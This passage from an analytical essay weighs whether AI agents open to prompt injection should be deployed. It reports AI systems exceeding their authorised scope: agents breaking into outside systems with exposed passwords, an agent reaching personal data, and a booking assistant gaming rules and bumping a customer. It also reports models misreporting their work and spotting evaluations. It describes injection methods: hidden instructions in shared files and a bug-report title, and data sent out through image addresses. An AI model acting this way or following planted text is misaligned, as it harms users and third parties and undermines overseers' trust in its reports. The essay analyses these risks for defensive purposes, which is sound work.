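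An ordinary software rule could have prevented the theft. An earlier version of Bankr had ignored everything Grok posted, to stop this kind of attack, but the rule was missing from the latest version. Bankr put a block back after the theft.

About two weeks later, on 19 May, Bankr announced that an attacker had got into 14 more wallets, and promised to refund the owners. Bitcoinist's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* names one owner, the entrepreneur Austen Allred, who lost his ether. The Merkle's *Bankr Exploit Exposes AI Trading Risks* reports a loss of at least $170,000, but Yu Xian, founder of the blockchain security firm SlowMist, traced $440,000 to three wallets linked to the attacker.

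The loss is real, but the cause is uncertain. Yu blamed prompt injection through Grok again and took that explanation from a reply by the @bankrbot account. Bankr posts its announcements from the same account as the bot's replies, so the bot may have written the explanation. Allred saw no sign that anyone had logged into his Bankr account and thought the attacker had obtained the wallets' private keys in some other way. Bankr also told users to check their computers for malware, which suggests it wasn't sure that an injection was responsible.

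#### The Cline release

The attack Khan described seems to have happened. He reported the flaw to Cline on 1 January 2026, followed up several times without an answer, and published on 9 February. Cline removed the agent the same day. By then Khan had noticed odd failures in Cline's nightly job from 31 January to 3 February, like those his own publicly available attack tool leaves behind.

Cline told him that it had cancelled all its publishing tokens and that an audit had found no unauthorised releases. In fact it had deleted the wrong token. On 17 February someone used the token that still worked to publish a new version of Cline's command-line program. *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account (Rizwan, 2026), confirms that the intruder had added a single step, which installed OpenClaw on the user's computer. Cline withdrew the version after about eight hours. Its more widely used add-ons for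 code editors weren't affected, according to The Hacker News (2026).

There were about 4,000 downloads in that time. OpenClaw is itself an AI agent, but the incident doesn't count as a hijacking of OpenClaw because the intruder was delivering it. Cline reported no malicious behaviour. The harm was that machines had an agent with wide access installed without their owners' consent, plus whatever time people spent removing it.

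Khan considers the bug-sorting agent the most obvious way in but says he can't be sure. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026), an outside analysis, dates the theft of the tokens to 27 January and attributes it more firmly to an injection in a bug report's title. It finds the evidence consistent with a researcher showing off rather than a criminal campaign. An intruder with worse intentions could have used the same token to publish malware.

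### Agent incidents without an injection

In several widely reported incidents of 2026, agents did damage without any prompt injection. *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator* (Townsend, 2026) covers a case in which the agent itself was the intruder. It allegedly logged into a system, found a weakness and reached personal data, and nobody had hijacked it.

The same goes for the agents that broke into outside systems while AI laboratories were testing them. In The Indian Express' *IT, finance firms among targets of rogue Anthropic, OpenAI agents*, an Indian official describes agents that went beyond their assigned tasks and used exposed passwords to get into companies' records. These cases count as injection only if an investigation finds that planted text triggered the agents' actions, and the official gives a different cause.

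In August an assistant in Australia booked gym classes further ahead than the rules allowed, and removed another customer from a waiting list to do it. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) attributed this to specification gaming. The incident matters to anyone deciding how much access to give an agent, but it would have happened even if every model were immune to injection.

### Why the record may understate the harm

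All three loss cases were publicly visible. Cryptocurrency transfers appear on an open ledger, Grok's reply was a public post, and anyone can inspect a package that Cline publishes. A contract forwarded from Maria's mailbox would leave no public trace. The known losses are therefore probably a poor sample of all losses, and thefts of private documents are the most likely to be missing.

Attackers also design injections to leave little evidence. The EchoLeak email told Copilot not to mention it. ShadowLeak sent the stolen data from OpenAI's servers, so the theft might never show up in the user's browser or in the monitoring software on a company's computers. A company's own logs may look legitimate, as they would in Maria's case. In the Indian cases, which involved valid passwords rather than injection, the affected organisations learned of the intrusions only when the laboratories told them.

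Companies that do look for injections may be using unsuitable detectors. Zhang and colleagues tested three general-purpose injection detectors on 10,000 résumés, 100 of which contained hidden text. One detector found 5 of the 100 and another found 7. The third found 87, but more than 99% of the résumés it flagged had no hidden text.

A victim who does find out may have no reason to tell anyone. Privacy laws can require a company to report a leak of personal data, but they often don't cover a leaked price list or a small theft. A company that refunds its customer can also keep the matter private. Cline's case became public largely because an outsider kept pressing. Cline had concluded from its first audit that users didn't need to do anything.

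### Why the record may overstate the harm

Publicity about demonstrations can make them look like attacks. Reddy and Gujral's subtitle calls EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, which is true in that Aim attacked a real product, but the paper reports no victims. Microsoft gave the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Both scores measure how bad an attack could be, whether or not anyone has ever exploited the flaw. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, covered four research teams that had broken AI agents within ten days in July. All four cases were research, but a reader who sees that many such stories in a fortnight may well conclude that agents are under constant attack.

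Details also get lost as a finding passes from one outlet to the next. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* opens by saying the open web is "slowly but surely filling up" with traps for agents, but the Google study it reports found mostly pranks, search-engine tricks and experiments. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* passed on a blog post whose headline turned Cline's 4,000 downloads into 4,000 compromised machines. A download count can include the same developer twice, or an automated system that nobody uses for anything else. The headline also presents the injection as established, though Khan had called it likely.

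Many of the reports come from companies that sell protection against injection, including Zscaler and Blue41. These companies have much more reason to publish the attacks they find than to report the months in which they found none. Their findings can still be true, and Zscaler did disclose that none of the payments matched.

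## What is the argument for withholding agents that can cause harm?

The argument for withholding agents doesn't depend on how many losses have already come to light. It depends on what an attacker could make an agent do, and it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The agent can cause serious harm.
2. An attacker can trigger that harm by planting text where the agent will read it.
3. No available defence rules this out.
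4. Some of the people who would suffer the harm have not agreed to the risk.
5. Therefore, nobody should deploy the agent until its developer can rule the harm out.

The four premises are factual claims, but the conclusion is about what people ought to do, so the argument needs a further principle. One possible principle is that people shouldn't expose others to serious harm without their agreement when not using the agent would avoid it. Someone could accept the premises but reject this principle or accept only a milder form of it.

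### Do the premises hold?

Whether an agent can cause serious harm depends mainly on its tools. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) note that an agent given access to a bank account so that it can shop for its user could also drain the account. An agent that can only add appointments to a calendar might waste its user's afternoon. The argument for withholding agents therefore applies only to those whose tools can cause serious harm.

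A list of tools doesn't always show which agents are dangerous. Mitchell and colleagues warn that operations that seem safe individually can combine in harmful ways. In EchoLeak, Copilot's access to company files and the chat window's automatic loading of images were useful features that together allowed data to leak. One theft can also lead to others, because an attacker can use stolen information to find new targets.

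Attackers can reach any agent that reads untrusted content, and they may need very little from the victim. *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs* (Schneier, 2025) discusses a demonstration in which a researcher, Bargury, shared a document with a victim's Google Drive. The document contained hidden instructions to find API keys, the passwords that programs use, and send them out in an image address, much as in EchoLeak. ChatGPT encountered these instructions when the victim asked it to summarise a meeting.

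The argument for withholding agents assumes only that attackers can use prompt injection to make them cause harm, not that many will. Someone can accept that confirmed losses are few and still favor withholding them if a single attack could do enough damage to justify it.

The premise that no defence rules out the harm is true in the sense that nobody can stop every injection, but some particular harms can be ruled out. An agent with no way to communicate with the outside, for example, can't send a contract to a stranger. The difficult cases are agents that need both to read strangers' text and to use the dangerous tool. *The Prompt Injection Problem*, by manveerc, reports that when Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 in February 2026 with every safeguard on, automated attacks hijacked a screen-operating agent 8% of the time on the first attempt and 50% of the time with unlimited attempts.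 In coding environments, no attack succeeded. Newer models do better. The premise would be equally true if the remaining chance were one in ten or one in a million, so it can't show by itself that the risk is too high.

In an essay on agents quoted by Willison (2025), Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan doubt that more defences will fully prevent prompt injection, and argue that each remedy creates a new opening. If developers mark untrusted text with delimiters, attackers include the delimiters, and if models rank instructions by source, attackers claim a higher rank. Adding a second model gives attackers another target. Memory is also a problem, because a summary of past conversations can preserve an injection, while wiping the memory loses context the agent needs.

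This argument fits StruQ, which attackers beat by imitating the system's developer. It is less convincing against CaMeL, where the second model has no tools, so an attacker who deceives it gains much less. The point about memory is more worrying for always-on agents like OpenAI's dots, which can't start afresh with every task.

Consent is a problem because agents handle other people's information. Maria accepted her provider's terms, but the client whose contract she keeps did not. Mitchell and colleagues mention that an agent with access to phone conversations and social media could publish intimate details about people who never agreed to its use.

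A lack of consent can't be enough to forbid an activity, though. Drivers expose pedestrians to a small risk of death without asking them, and requiring everyone's agreement would stop most of ordinary life. People usually accept such risks when they are small and when those exposed also benefit from the practice. Maria's client gets little from the hour Maria saves and could bear much of the loss from a leak, so Maria has good reason to be more careful with the client's documents than with her own. How much more careful depends on the size of the risk.

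### Three versions of the argument

The missing principle can be strict or mild, and each form leads to a different policy. An any-harm ban would withhold every agent that an attacker could use to do any damage, including the one that adds appointments to Maria's calendar. A grave-harm ban would withhold only agents that could do grave or irreversible damage, such as emptying someone's savings or wiping a hospital's records. A test-based delay would withhold an agent until it passed a test set in advance.

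"Grave or irreversible" is an imprecise standard. Once a stranger has read an email, that can't be undone, so a ban on all irreversible harm would cover nearly every agent that can send email, even if the content is trivial. The $200,000 theft through Grok was much more serious than most leaks, yet most of the money was recovered. A workable ban on grave harm would have to consider both the size of the loss and the chance of undoing it, and someone would have to set the threshold.

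### Would an any-harm ban rule out human staff?

Suppose that instead of using an AI assistant, Maria employs a secretary, Tom, who can read her mail and send contracts. A stranger could write to him posing as the structural engineer, a kind of fraud that office workers already face, and no training can guarantee that he will never be fooled. Maria's clients haven't agreed to this risk either. All four premises are true of Tom, so the principle behind a ban on any agent that can cause harm would also forbid Maria from hiring him.

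Almost nobody would accept that. Defenders of the ban therefore need a relevant difference between Tom and an agent, and they have several candidates.

Mitchell and colleagues worry that attackers could use hijacked agents for automated attacks at scale. A criminal can email 10,000 secretaries as easily as 10,000 agents, but agents make a successful deception easier to exploit. An attacker who fools a secretary must keep up the deception to get each further document, while a hijacked agent can search the whole mailbox by itself. It may also spread the attack. *Prompt injection is not the new SQL injection*, an article by the security company Steelwise, cites an email worm that copied itself between inboxes through AI systems while stealing data.

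One argument for withholding agents is that they act faster than people. Tom might take an hour to find a contract, and in that time he could have second thoughts or mention the request to Maria. An agent can find and send it in seconds. In the talk that Infosecurity Magazine covered, Ariel Fogel called for monitoring that runs as fast as the agents do. Developers can also slow an agent down, for example by holding outgoing mail for half an hour, so speed is a stronger argument for adding delays than for a ban.

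Many agents run on the same model and share its weaknesses, so one injection can hijack thousands of them at once, while most injections will hijack almost none. If human secretaries each decided independently, the number fooled would vary less from one scam to the next, even if the average were the same.

The contrast between people and copies of an agent isn't absolute, because a good scam works on many people and the copies have different users and inboxes. If the losses simply add up, identical copies are no worse on average. They are worse if the harm grows faster than the number of victims, perhaps because an insurer could pay 50 claims at once but not 10,000. But copies can be fixed faster, since one repair can reach all of them, as Microsoft's fix for EchoLeak did, whereas no one can retrain every secretary in a week.

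Tom knows he could lose his job or, if he was in on the theft, go to prison. An agent has no comparable stake in the outcome, but the company that makes or uses it does if the law or its customers hold the company responsible. Accountability also does less to prevent honest mistakes, such as a secretary being deceived, than deliberate wrongdoing.

Fogel also says that companies designed many of their controls for people. He says that lists of approved commands sometimes helped attackers, because the lists already included the commands they needed. In other cases, the agent's own output changed the limits of the sandbox meant to contain it. An employer who gives an agent the same access and controls as Tom may therefore be taking a larger risk than the comparison suggests.

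These differences justify giving an agent less access than a trusted employee gets. They also strengthen the case for banning agents that can cause grave harm, especially when thousands of copies have the same powers. But they don't justify banning agents that can cause any harm at all. An agent that can only add appointments is fast, widely copied and impossible to punish, but it could still do Maria far less damage than Tom could.

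### How far the advocates of withholding go

The researchers and organisations best known for urging caution mostly stop well short of an any-harm ban. Mitchell and colleagues, who worked at the AI company Hugging Face, come closest to a general prohibition, but they direct it at one kind of agent. They distinguish five levels by how much the model controls:

| Level | What the model controls |
|---|---|
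| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs |
| Router | Which of several prepared paths the program takes |
| Tool call | Which function to run, and with what inputs |
| Multi-step agent | Which step comes next, and whether to continue |
| Fully autonomous agent | The code itself, which it writes and runs |

"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" opposes building fully autonomous agents, which it defines as systems that can write and run their own code beyond predefined constraints. It argues that semi-autonomous systems, where people keep some control, offer a better balance of risk and benefit. At the first four of its five levels of autonomy, developers decide what code the agent can use and can block communication with outsiders. An agent at the fifth level writes its own code and may create breaches that developers didn't foresee.

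This line doesn't match the danger from injection very well. Maria's original assistant is a multi-step agent, which the line permits, yet it can forward a contract using only the tools its developer supplied. Blocking outside communication would stop the leak, but it would also stop the assistant from sending her email. Coding agents, which do write and run programs, had the lowest attack success rate in the Sonnet 4.6 tests, though a successful attack on one could do more damage. A coding agent in a strict sandbox also arguably has the predefined constraints that Mitchell and colleagues want.

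Mitchell and colleagues base their conclusion that risk grows with autonomy on sorting product claims, surveys and earlier research by the values at stake, not on measurements. They also cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles approaching and people discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. The case supports human oversight, but it worked because those people had independent information. Someone who approves an agent's email after reading only the message that deceived the agent has no such information. Their paper was published in February 2025, so they were judging agents at an early stage of commercial development.

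In a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C writes that if a system's security can't tolerate the risk that remains after other measures, it "may not be a good use case for LLMs". This amounts to advice against deploying agents that could cause grave harm, but it sets no threshold, so each organisation has to decide how much risk it can tolerate. Most of the post is about making attacks less likely and less damaging in systems that are deployed.

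Gartner's advice from the same month is firmer but narrower. Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* reports that the firm told companies to block AI browsers until they can adequately manage the risks. APH Networks' *Security Experts Warn Companies to 'Block All AI Browsers Now'* quotes the firm as calling these browsers "too risky for general adoption by most organizations". The advice doesn't cover other agents or private use, and "adequately" allows for some remaining risk.

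Gartner also gave reasons other than injection, including that agents can make expensive wrong purchases and that employees can have the browser complete their security training for them. Better resistance to injection would not fix either problem. Anthropic's later browser tests of Opus 5 weaken the injection argument, but only for that product.

Security Boulevard's *Gartner’s AI Browser Ban* (2025) calls the ban futile because the technology has already spread throughout companies. That may be overstated, since an employer can block a program on its own computers. But staff who find the tools useful may move their work to personal devices, where the employer can't control what the agent reads or sends.

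In an August 2025 post, Schneier wrote that there were "zero agentic AI systems" secure against these attacks and that people should stop and think before deploying any, but he didn't say they should never deploy them. According to Evron, in *Are AI Agents Compromised By Design?*, Schneier and Raghavan wrote two months later that designers can give an agent only two of three properties, which are being fast, smart and secure. If they are right, a designer could make an agent secure by making it slower or less capable, which supports restricting agents at least as much as withholding them.

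His more recent position seems closer to containment. Steelwise refers its readers to one of his blog posts and a related essay in the law and security publication *Lawfare*, and it advises them to assume that attackers will get in and to limit what they can do next. In 2026, his blog also covered Opus 5's improved resistance to injection. Neither contradicts his original claim, because a system can become much more resistant without being secure against every attack.

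The security researcher Johann Rehberger worries about how organisations react when nothing goes wrong. In a December 2025 essay, he applied the sociologist Diane Vaughan's idea of the normalisation of deviance to AI. Willison (2025) explains that an organisation ignores its safety rules, gets away with it, and gradually makes the unsafe practice part of its culture. The standard example is the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers had found damage to the rubber seals in the booster rockets after earlier flights, but the shuttles kept returning safely and managers came to treat the damage as acceptable. In January 1986 a seal failed and seven people died.

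According to daily.dev's summary of his essay, Rehberger sees the same pattern in companies that take an absence of successful attacks as proof of security, then drop sandboxes, least privilege and human oversight to work faster. Those controls make deployment safer, so he is warning against relaxing them more than arguing that agents should be withheld. Willison had similarly been worrying that people might not care about injection until it caused a headline-grabbing loss.

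This argument gives good reason not to treat the short list of confirmed losses as evidence that agents are safe. It doesn't prove that they are unsafe, because a company with good defences would also see few losses. To find out whether its agents are safe, a company would have to look for near misses, such as injections that reached an agent and nearly succeeded. If it doesn't keep or read the records that would show them, its lack of losses is little evidence of safety.

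### The precautionary principle

Many arguments for withholding a technology rely on the precautionary principle, the idea that people should act to prevent a serious harm without waiting for proof that it will happen. In an influential version, the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures when there are threats of serious or irreversible damage. Stronger versions put the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. People who argue for withholding agents use a strong version when they require the developer to rule out the harm.

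People usually apply the precautionary principle when nobody knows whether something is harmful, as with a new chemical. With prompt injection, researchers already know how the harm happens, but not how often attackers will cause it or how much damage they will do. If the worst outcome is severe and its probability is unknown, a developer has some reason to give that outcome extra weight.

Waiting is also easier to reverse than deploying. A hospital that holds back an agent this year can introduce it next year, but it can't recall patient records once they have leaked. David C fears that prompt injection will cause a wave of attacks like the one from SQL injection if companies build language models into most of their applications without planning for it. Researchers described SQL injection in the 1990s, but it peaked around 2010, after SQL had become a core part of many websites that had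 little protection. It took a decade of breaches before better defaults made it rare. Agents may fare worse, because their developers have no reliable fix to adopt, as web developers did.

The main objection is that withholding agents has risks too. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that a strong precautionary principle is paralysing because it forbids every option, including doing nothing. Mitchell and colleagues themselves mention an agent that could help a blind person navigate busy staircases. A principle that forbids any serious risk would rule out both releasing this agent, which exposes the user to hijacking, and withholding it, which leaves the user to manage the stairs without it.

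The principle gives clearer guidance when the harm from going ahead would be much worse, or much harder to undo, than the harm from waiting. If Maria waits a year for an email assistant, she loses some time each week. If a hijacked assistant sends a client's confidential plans to a competitor, she may lose the client for good. She has a reasonable case for waiting, or for using an assistant that can't send mail. The blind user's case is harder because both choices could end in a serious injury. The principle therefore supports a grave-harm ban where waiting does little harm, but its support is weaker where people would lose important benefits by waiting.

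### Withholding until an agent passes a test

Developers sometimes withhold models that fail their tests. In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October for use in ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that Astra behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests. In some tests, Astra gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking with the user.

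Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model sometimes used outside tools or services when doing so could be unsafe. It had also become less likely to give up before finishing a task. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to get an agent to push through obstacles while staying within its permitted scope.

The reported reasons for withholding GPT-6.1 were deception and exceeding authorised scope, not prompt injection. OpenAI also tests for these problems separately. Its card for GPT-6 Astra puts prompt injection under robustness, and puts avoiding deception and obeying restrictions under alignment, which concerns whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The problems may be connected in practice, since an agent that already tends to exceed its instructions is probably easier for an attacker to manipulate. But GPT-6.1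 is a precedent for withholding an agent model because of its own behaviour, not because of what attackers could make it do.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that GPT-6 Astra itself also came out some weeks late because of the pause after the Hugging Face incident and extra safety work. OpenAI says its models must pass an alignment evaluation before its own staff can use them.

Shelving GPT-6.1 caused only a short delay. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months later. The delay affected customers relatively little because they still had GPT-6 Astra. A company can hold back one upgrade much more easily than it can withdraw every agent that reads email.

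In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes a finding from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) that GPT-6.2 was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. The two models performed similarly on most other alignment tests. Inaccurate reporting was one reason OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1. Jain had said that GPT-6.1 "didn't quite meet the bar", but her quoted comments give no figure for the bar, so outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.2 met the standard that GPT-6.1 missed or whether OpenAI relaxed it.

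Tests can also mislead if a model behaves differently during them. The GPT-6.2 card, as thezvi quotes it, reports more signs than before that the model recognises evaluations. Such a model might be more suspicious of strange emails in a test than in Maria's inbox.

A test for injection has a further limit, because no number of failed attacks can show that the risk is zero. Suppose n independent attempts all fail. The highest success rate p still consistent with that result, at the usual 95% confidence level, satisfies

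(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For large n, this gives p ≈ 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would therefore take about 30,000 failed attempts, compared with the 2,638 in OpenAI's test of dots. Showing that it is below 1 in a million would take about 3 million. Even then, the result would cover only attacks like those in the test.

No agent could pass a test that required its developer to rule out all risk. If deployment were delayed until an agent passed a test, the test would have to specify the harm, the attacker and the attack success rate people would accept, unless the agent's design made the harm impossible. Someone would have to set that rate before seeing the results, ideally someone other than the company waiting to launch.

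## What is the argument for deploying agents despite the remaining risk?

Developers who release agents argue that an agent can be worth using even if attackers sometimes hijack it, much as people keep using email although criminals use it for fraud. On this view, a developer should make hijackings rare, limit the damage they can do, and release the agent if its benefits outweigh the remaining harm.

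### What the developers have said

In its December 2025 post about Atlas, OpenAI compared prompt injection to scams and social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving away money, information or access. OpenAI doesn't expect to eliminate prompt injection, just as nobody expects to eliminate scams. It proposed continuously finding attacks and fixing the weaknesses they expose.

In this cycle, OpenAI's automated attacker writes an injection and tries it in a simulator. It receives a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions, revises the injection and tries again. When the attacker finds a new kind of attack that works, OpenAI trains the agent against it and looks for other fixes, such as changes to monitoring or the agent's standing instructions. OpenAI hopes to stay ahead of outside attackers because it can read its models' private reasoning, knows its own defences and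 has a lot of computing power for the search. Its aim is to make attacks "increasingly difficult and costly". *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes Google's aim for its browser agent in almost the same words.

Later statements put more weight on limiting damage. In March 2026, OpenAI wrote that the most effective real attacks increasingly resembled social engineering. Outside researchers had reported an email attack in 2025 that read like a routine follow-up about staff restructuring and worked 50% of the time in testing. OpenAI argued that recognising such an email is as hard as recognising a lie. It advised developers to build the controls that a human employee would need in the same position.

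Anthropic took a similar position in a May 2026 engineering post. It accepted that any probabilistic defence will miss some attacks, and said its engineers had put the most effort into limiting what an agent can reach. According to ZenML's *Containment Architectures for AI Agents Across Product Lines*, a year earlier the company would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, but by 2026 such access was routine and was making its developers more productive.

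Google relies partly on human approval. In *Future Mode Part 2*, Berschadski (2026) writes that Chrome's agent asks the user before it finalises a contract, submits a payment or sends a mass email. He adds that a separate checking model instantly blocks the action in an attempted hijacking by injection. He sounds more certain than Parker, who eight months earlier described some of the defences as probabilistic and admitted that Google's injection detector can't flag everything.

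The developers have published little of the information needed to compare benefits with harms. OpenAI acknowledged a tradeoff in its December post but didn't quantify either side. A spokesperson also declined to say whether that month's update had measurably reduced successful injections, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says AI browsers may always be vulnerable to prompt injection attacks*. Anthropic was more open in November 2025, when it extended its Chrome agent from a research preview to all Max subscribers. It reported that its own automated attacker still had a 1.4% success rate against Opus 4.5 with the newest safeguards, and called even 1% a "meaningful risk". But it didn't estimate how much harm a successful attack would do.

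### Does the comparison with scams mislead?

The Decoder's article on the December post objects to comparing prompt injection with scams. It argues that scams exploit human weaknesses such as inattention and time pressure, which training can reduce, while injection exploits a flaw in the design of language models, which only the developer can fix. The comparison therefore shifts responsibility onto users, or at least suggests that it's acceptable for agents to fall for attacks because people do. The article concludes that using agents for banking or confidential documents is hard to justify until someone solves the underlying flaw.

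The objection is right about some attacks. In one successful template from the public competition, attackers told models that they were inside a simulation with its own control panel. Maria's imaginary secretary, Tom, would hardly believe that if he read it in a client's email, and he wouldn't see white text on a white background. But other attacks are lies that could also fool a careful person, such as a forged approval or a false new address for the engineer.

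It also isn't clear why the cause of the weakness should decide whether to deploy. Maria's client loses the same contract whether the attacker deceived a person or a model, so the rate of successful attacks and the damage they do seem more relevant. The Decoder's evidence on the rate is out of date, because newer models do much better than Opus 4.5, the model it cited. Its figure of more than three successful attacks in ten matches Opus 4.5's result after ten attempts with very strong attacks.

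The point about responsibility is stronger. In its December post, OpenAI advises users to check confirmation requests carefully and avoid broad instructions, such as telling the agent to take whatever action their email needs. In February 2026 it introduced Lockdown Mode, a stricter setting for higher-risk users, which is also optional. These measures are sensible, but users can't retrain the model and won't see most attacks coming.

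However, the comparison can also place the burden on whoever designs the system, which is where The Decoder says it belongs. OpenAI's own example is a cap on the refunds that support staff can give.

### Comparing the benefit with the expected loss

The comparison with scams is part of a more general argument. People use cars, payment cards and email despite dangers that nobody can remove, because they think the benefits outweigh the harm. A ban on every technology with a flaw that can't be fixed would rule out most of what people use.

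These examples support deployment less directly than they seem to. Drivers have seat belts and insurance, and banks often refund card fraud. Insurers and banks can also estimate losses from decades of records, while the record for agents is short and incomplete. People also give up some flawed technologies. Adobe spent years patching security holes in Flash Player, a browser plug-in for video and games, then retired it at the end of 2020, once ordinary web standards could do most of the same things.

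The argument therefore depends on an actual comparison for each kind of agent. A simple rule is to deploy an agent if, over a year,

benefit > hostile inputs × attack success rate × average loss

Hostile inputs are the injections that reach the agent, and the average loss is the average per successful injection. The right-hand side is the expected loss, which is the yearly loss averaged over many years or many similar users.

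Suppose Maria's assistant saves her 90 hours a year, which she values at $50 each, and costs her $500. Her net benefit is $4,000 before any losses from hijacking. Suppose also that 200 hostile messages reach the assistant each year and that each has a 0.5% chance of hijacking it, the rate for Opus 4.5 in the public competition. She should then expect one hijacking a year on average (200 × 0.005 = 1), so the assistant is worth it to her only if the average hijacking costs her less than $4,000.

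If the attempts are independent, the chance of a year with no hijackings is 0.995^200, or about 37%, even when the expected number is one. Maria could therefore conclude very little from a first year without one.

The answer depends heavily on the attack success rate. TechRepublic reports that indirect injections succeeded at average rates of 2.94% to 3.77% against three GPT-5.6 models in OpenAI's tests. At those rates, 200 messages would produce about six to eight hijackings, and Maria could accept an average loss of only about $530 to $680 per hijacking. At GPT-6 Astra's rate of 0.21%, she could accept about $9,500. None of these rates was measured in ordinary inboxes.

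The benefit of a risky assistant should also be compared with that of a more limited one, since that is usually the alternative. If an assistant that could read and summarise but not send would give Maria $3,000 of the $4,000, the ability to send is worth only $1,000 a year to her. She should compare that amount with the losses that sending makes possible.

### What the average hides

Suppose 99 hijackings in 100 cost Maria $500 each, but the remaining one costs $300,000 because a client sues her over leaked plans. The average cost per hijacking is $3,495, so the assistant passes the test. But Maria would face a 1% chance each year of a loss that could close her practice, and saving a couple of hours a week may not seem worth that risk. Unless she can insure against the large loss, she has good reason not to decide on the average alone.

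Rare losses are also easy to overlook. If the worst case cost $1 million, the average loss would be about $10,500 and the assistant would fail the test by a wide margin. Yet Maria would have a 90% chance of going ten years without the worst case, and during that time her records would show only hijackings that cost $500 each. Willison evidently meant a rare disaster of this kind when he predicted "a challenger disaster for coding agents security" for 2026.

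The calculation also changes when other people bear the losses. Suppose the average hijacking costs Maria $1,000 and her clients $6,000. Using the assistant still makes sense for her because she gains $4,000 and loses $1,000, but the total loss of $7,000 exceeds her gain. The developer may have even less reason to withhold the assistant, because it earns money from every user and may pay for few of the losses. Legal liability can change both calculations by making Maria or the developer pay for what the clients lose.

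Nor is the number of hostile inputs fixed. An attacker who wants money will invest in an injection only if

agents reached × attack success rate × gain per success > cost of the attack

An attack that costs $20,000 to develop, succeeds 0.5% of the time and brings in $100 per success is profitable only if it can reach more than 40,000 agents. Serious criminals may therefore not bother with agents while few people use them, but this reason for low losses will disappear as agents spread. If Maria received 2,000 hostile messages a year instead of 200, she should expect ten hijackings a year and could accept an average loss of only $400 per hijacking.

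The same calculation is the best argument for making attacks difficult and costly, even if that doesn't stop them all. If the success rate were cut to 0.05%, the attacker would have to reach 400,000 agents to break even, and a cap on payments would reduce the gain from each success. These measures do less to deter someone who would make the effort for a single victim, such as a competitor who wants Maria's plans.

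### How large are the benefits?

The most detailed evidence here comes from programming. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling productivity with AI, measured in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues normally review before accepting. Monthly pull requests per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

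Some of that rise could have had other causes, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI tools with that of coworkers in the same months. Their main estimate is that adopting and using the tools raised output by a factor of 1.46 by April 2026. Two other methods put the average gain after adoption at only about 14% and 18%, and neither was statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think those methods understate an effect that grows with use.

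The company was a favourable case, since it paid for the tools without limits and encouraged people to experiment. The gain was also expensive, as spending on Claude Code, the main tool, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. He and colleagues found evidence that developers weren't simply splitting their work into smaller pieces to meet the target, but couldn't measure what the extra code was worth.

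Each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share with automated review rose to 84%. The company didn't reverse a larger share of changes afterwards, which is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But human reviewers might notice code that a hijacked agent had added, so the company gained speed partly by weakening one of its defences against injection.

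More code also doesn't mean equally more useful software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where many programmers store and share their work. Developers who adopted every generation of AI tool recorded 180% more commits (saved sets of code changes) and worked on 50% more projects, but published only 30% more releases (finished versions that people can install).

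Even that 30% didn't come entirely from agents. Autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types but takes no actions, raised releases by 10%, and agents that work alongside the developer raised them by a further 20%. Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers didn't calculate an effect on releases for agents that work unattended, because those agents can't release software directly.

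Demirer and colleagues also found that the number of new apps across four app marketplaces had grown since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months hadn't increased in any of the four. They attribute the gap between code and releases to people still having to review, test and launch what the tools write. They couldn't measure quality directly, and their data leave out software that companies build for internal use, so they may be missing some of the benefit.

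These studies suggest that coding agents bring a real benefit, but that a company would overestimate it by measuring the amount of code produced. They provide much less evidence about Maria's assistant, because neither covered email or browser agents, and neither subtracted losses from attacks. For browser agents, there is more opinion than measurement. Dir.bg's *OpenAI признава*, a Bulgarian article from December 2025, reports that some specialists thought the benefits didn't yet fully justify the risks, especially when an agent could reach private correspondence and financial services.

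### Would people turn to less protected agents?

Another argument for deployment is that if careful developers withhold their agents, people will use less secure ones. This argument holds only if agents differ a good deal in how well they resist injection and enough people would switch.

Safeguards can make a large difference. In Anthropic's November 2025 tests, the attacker succeeded 7.6% to 11.1% of the time against four Claude models with the Chrome agent's original safeguards, and 1.4% to 2.4% of the time with the improved ones. Opus 5's 0% attack success rate in the later browser tests also depended on Anthropic's Auto Mode. The Decoder reports a rate of 3.7% without it.

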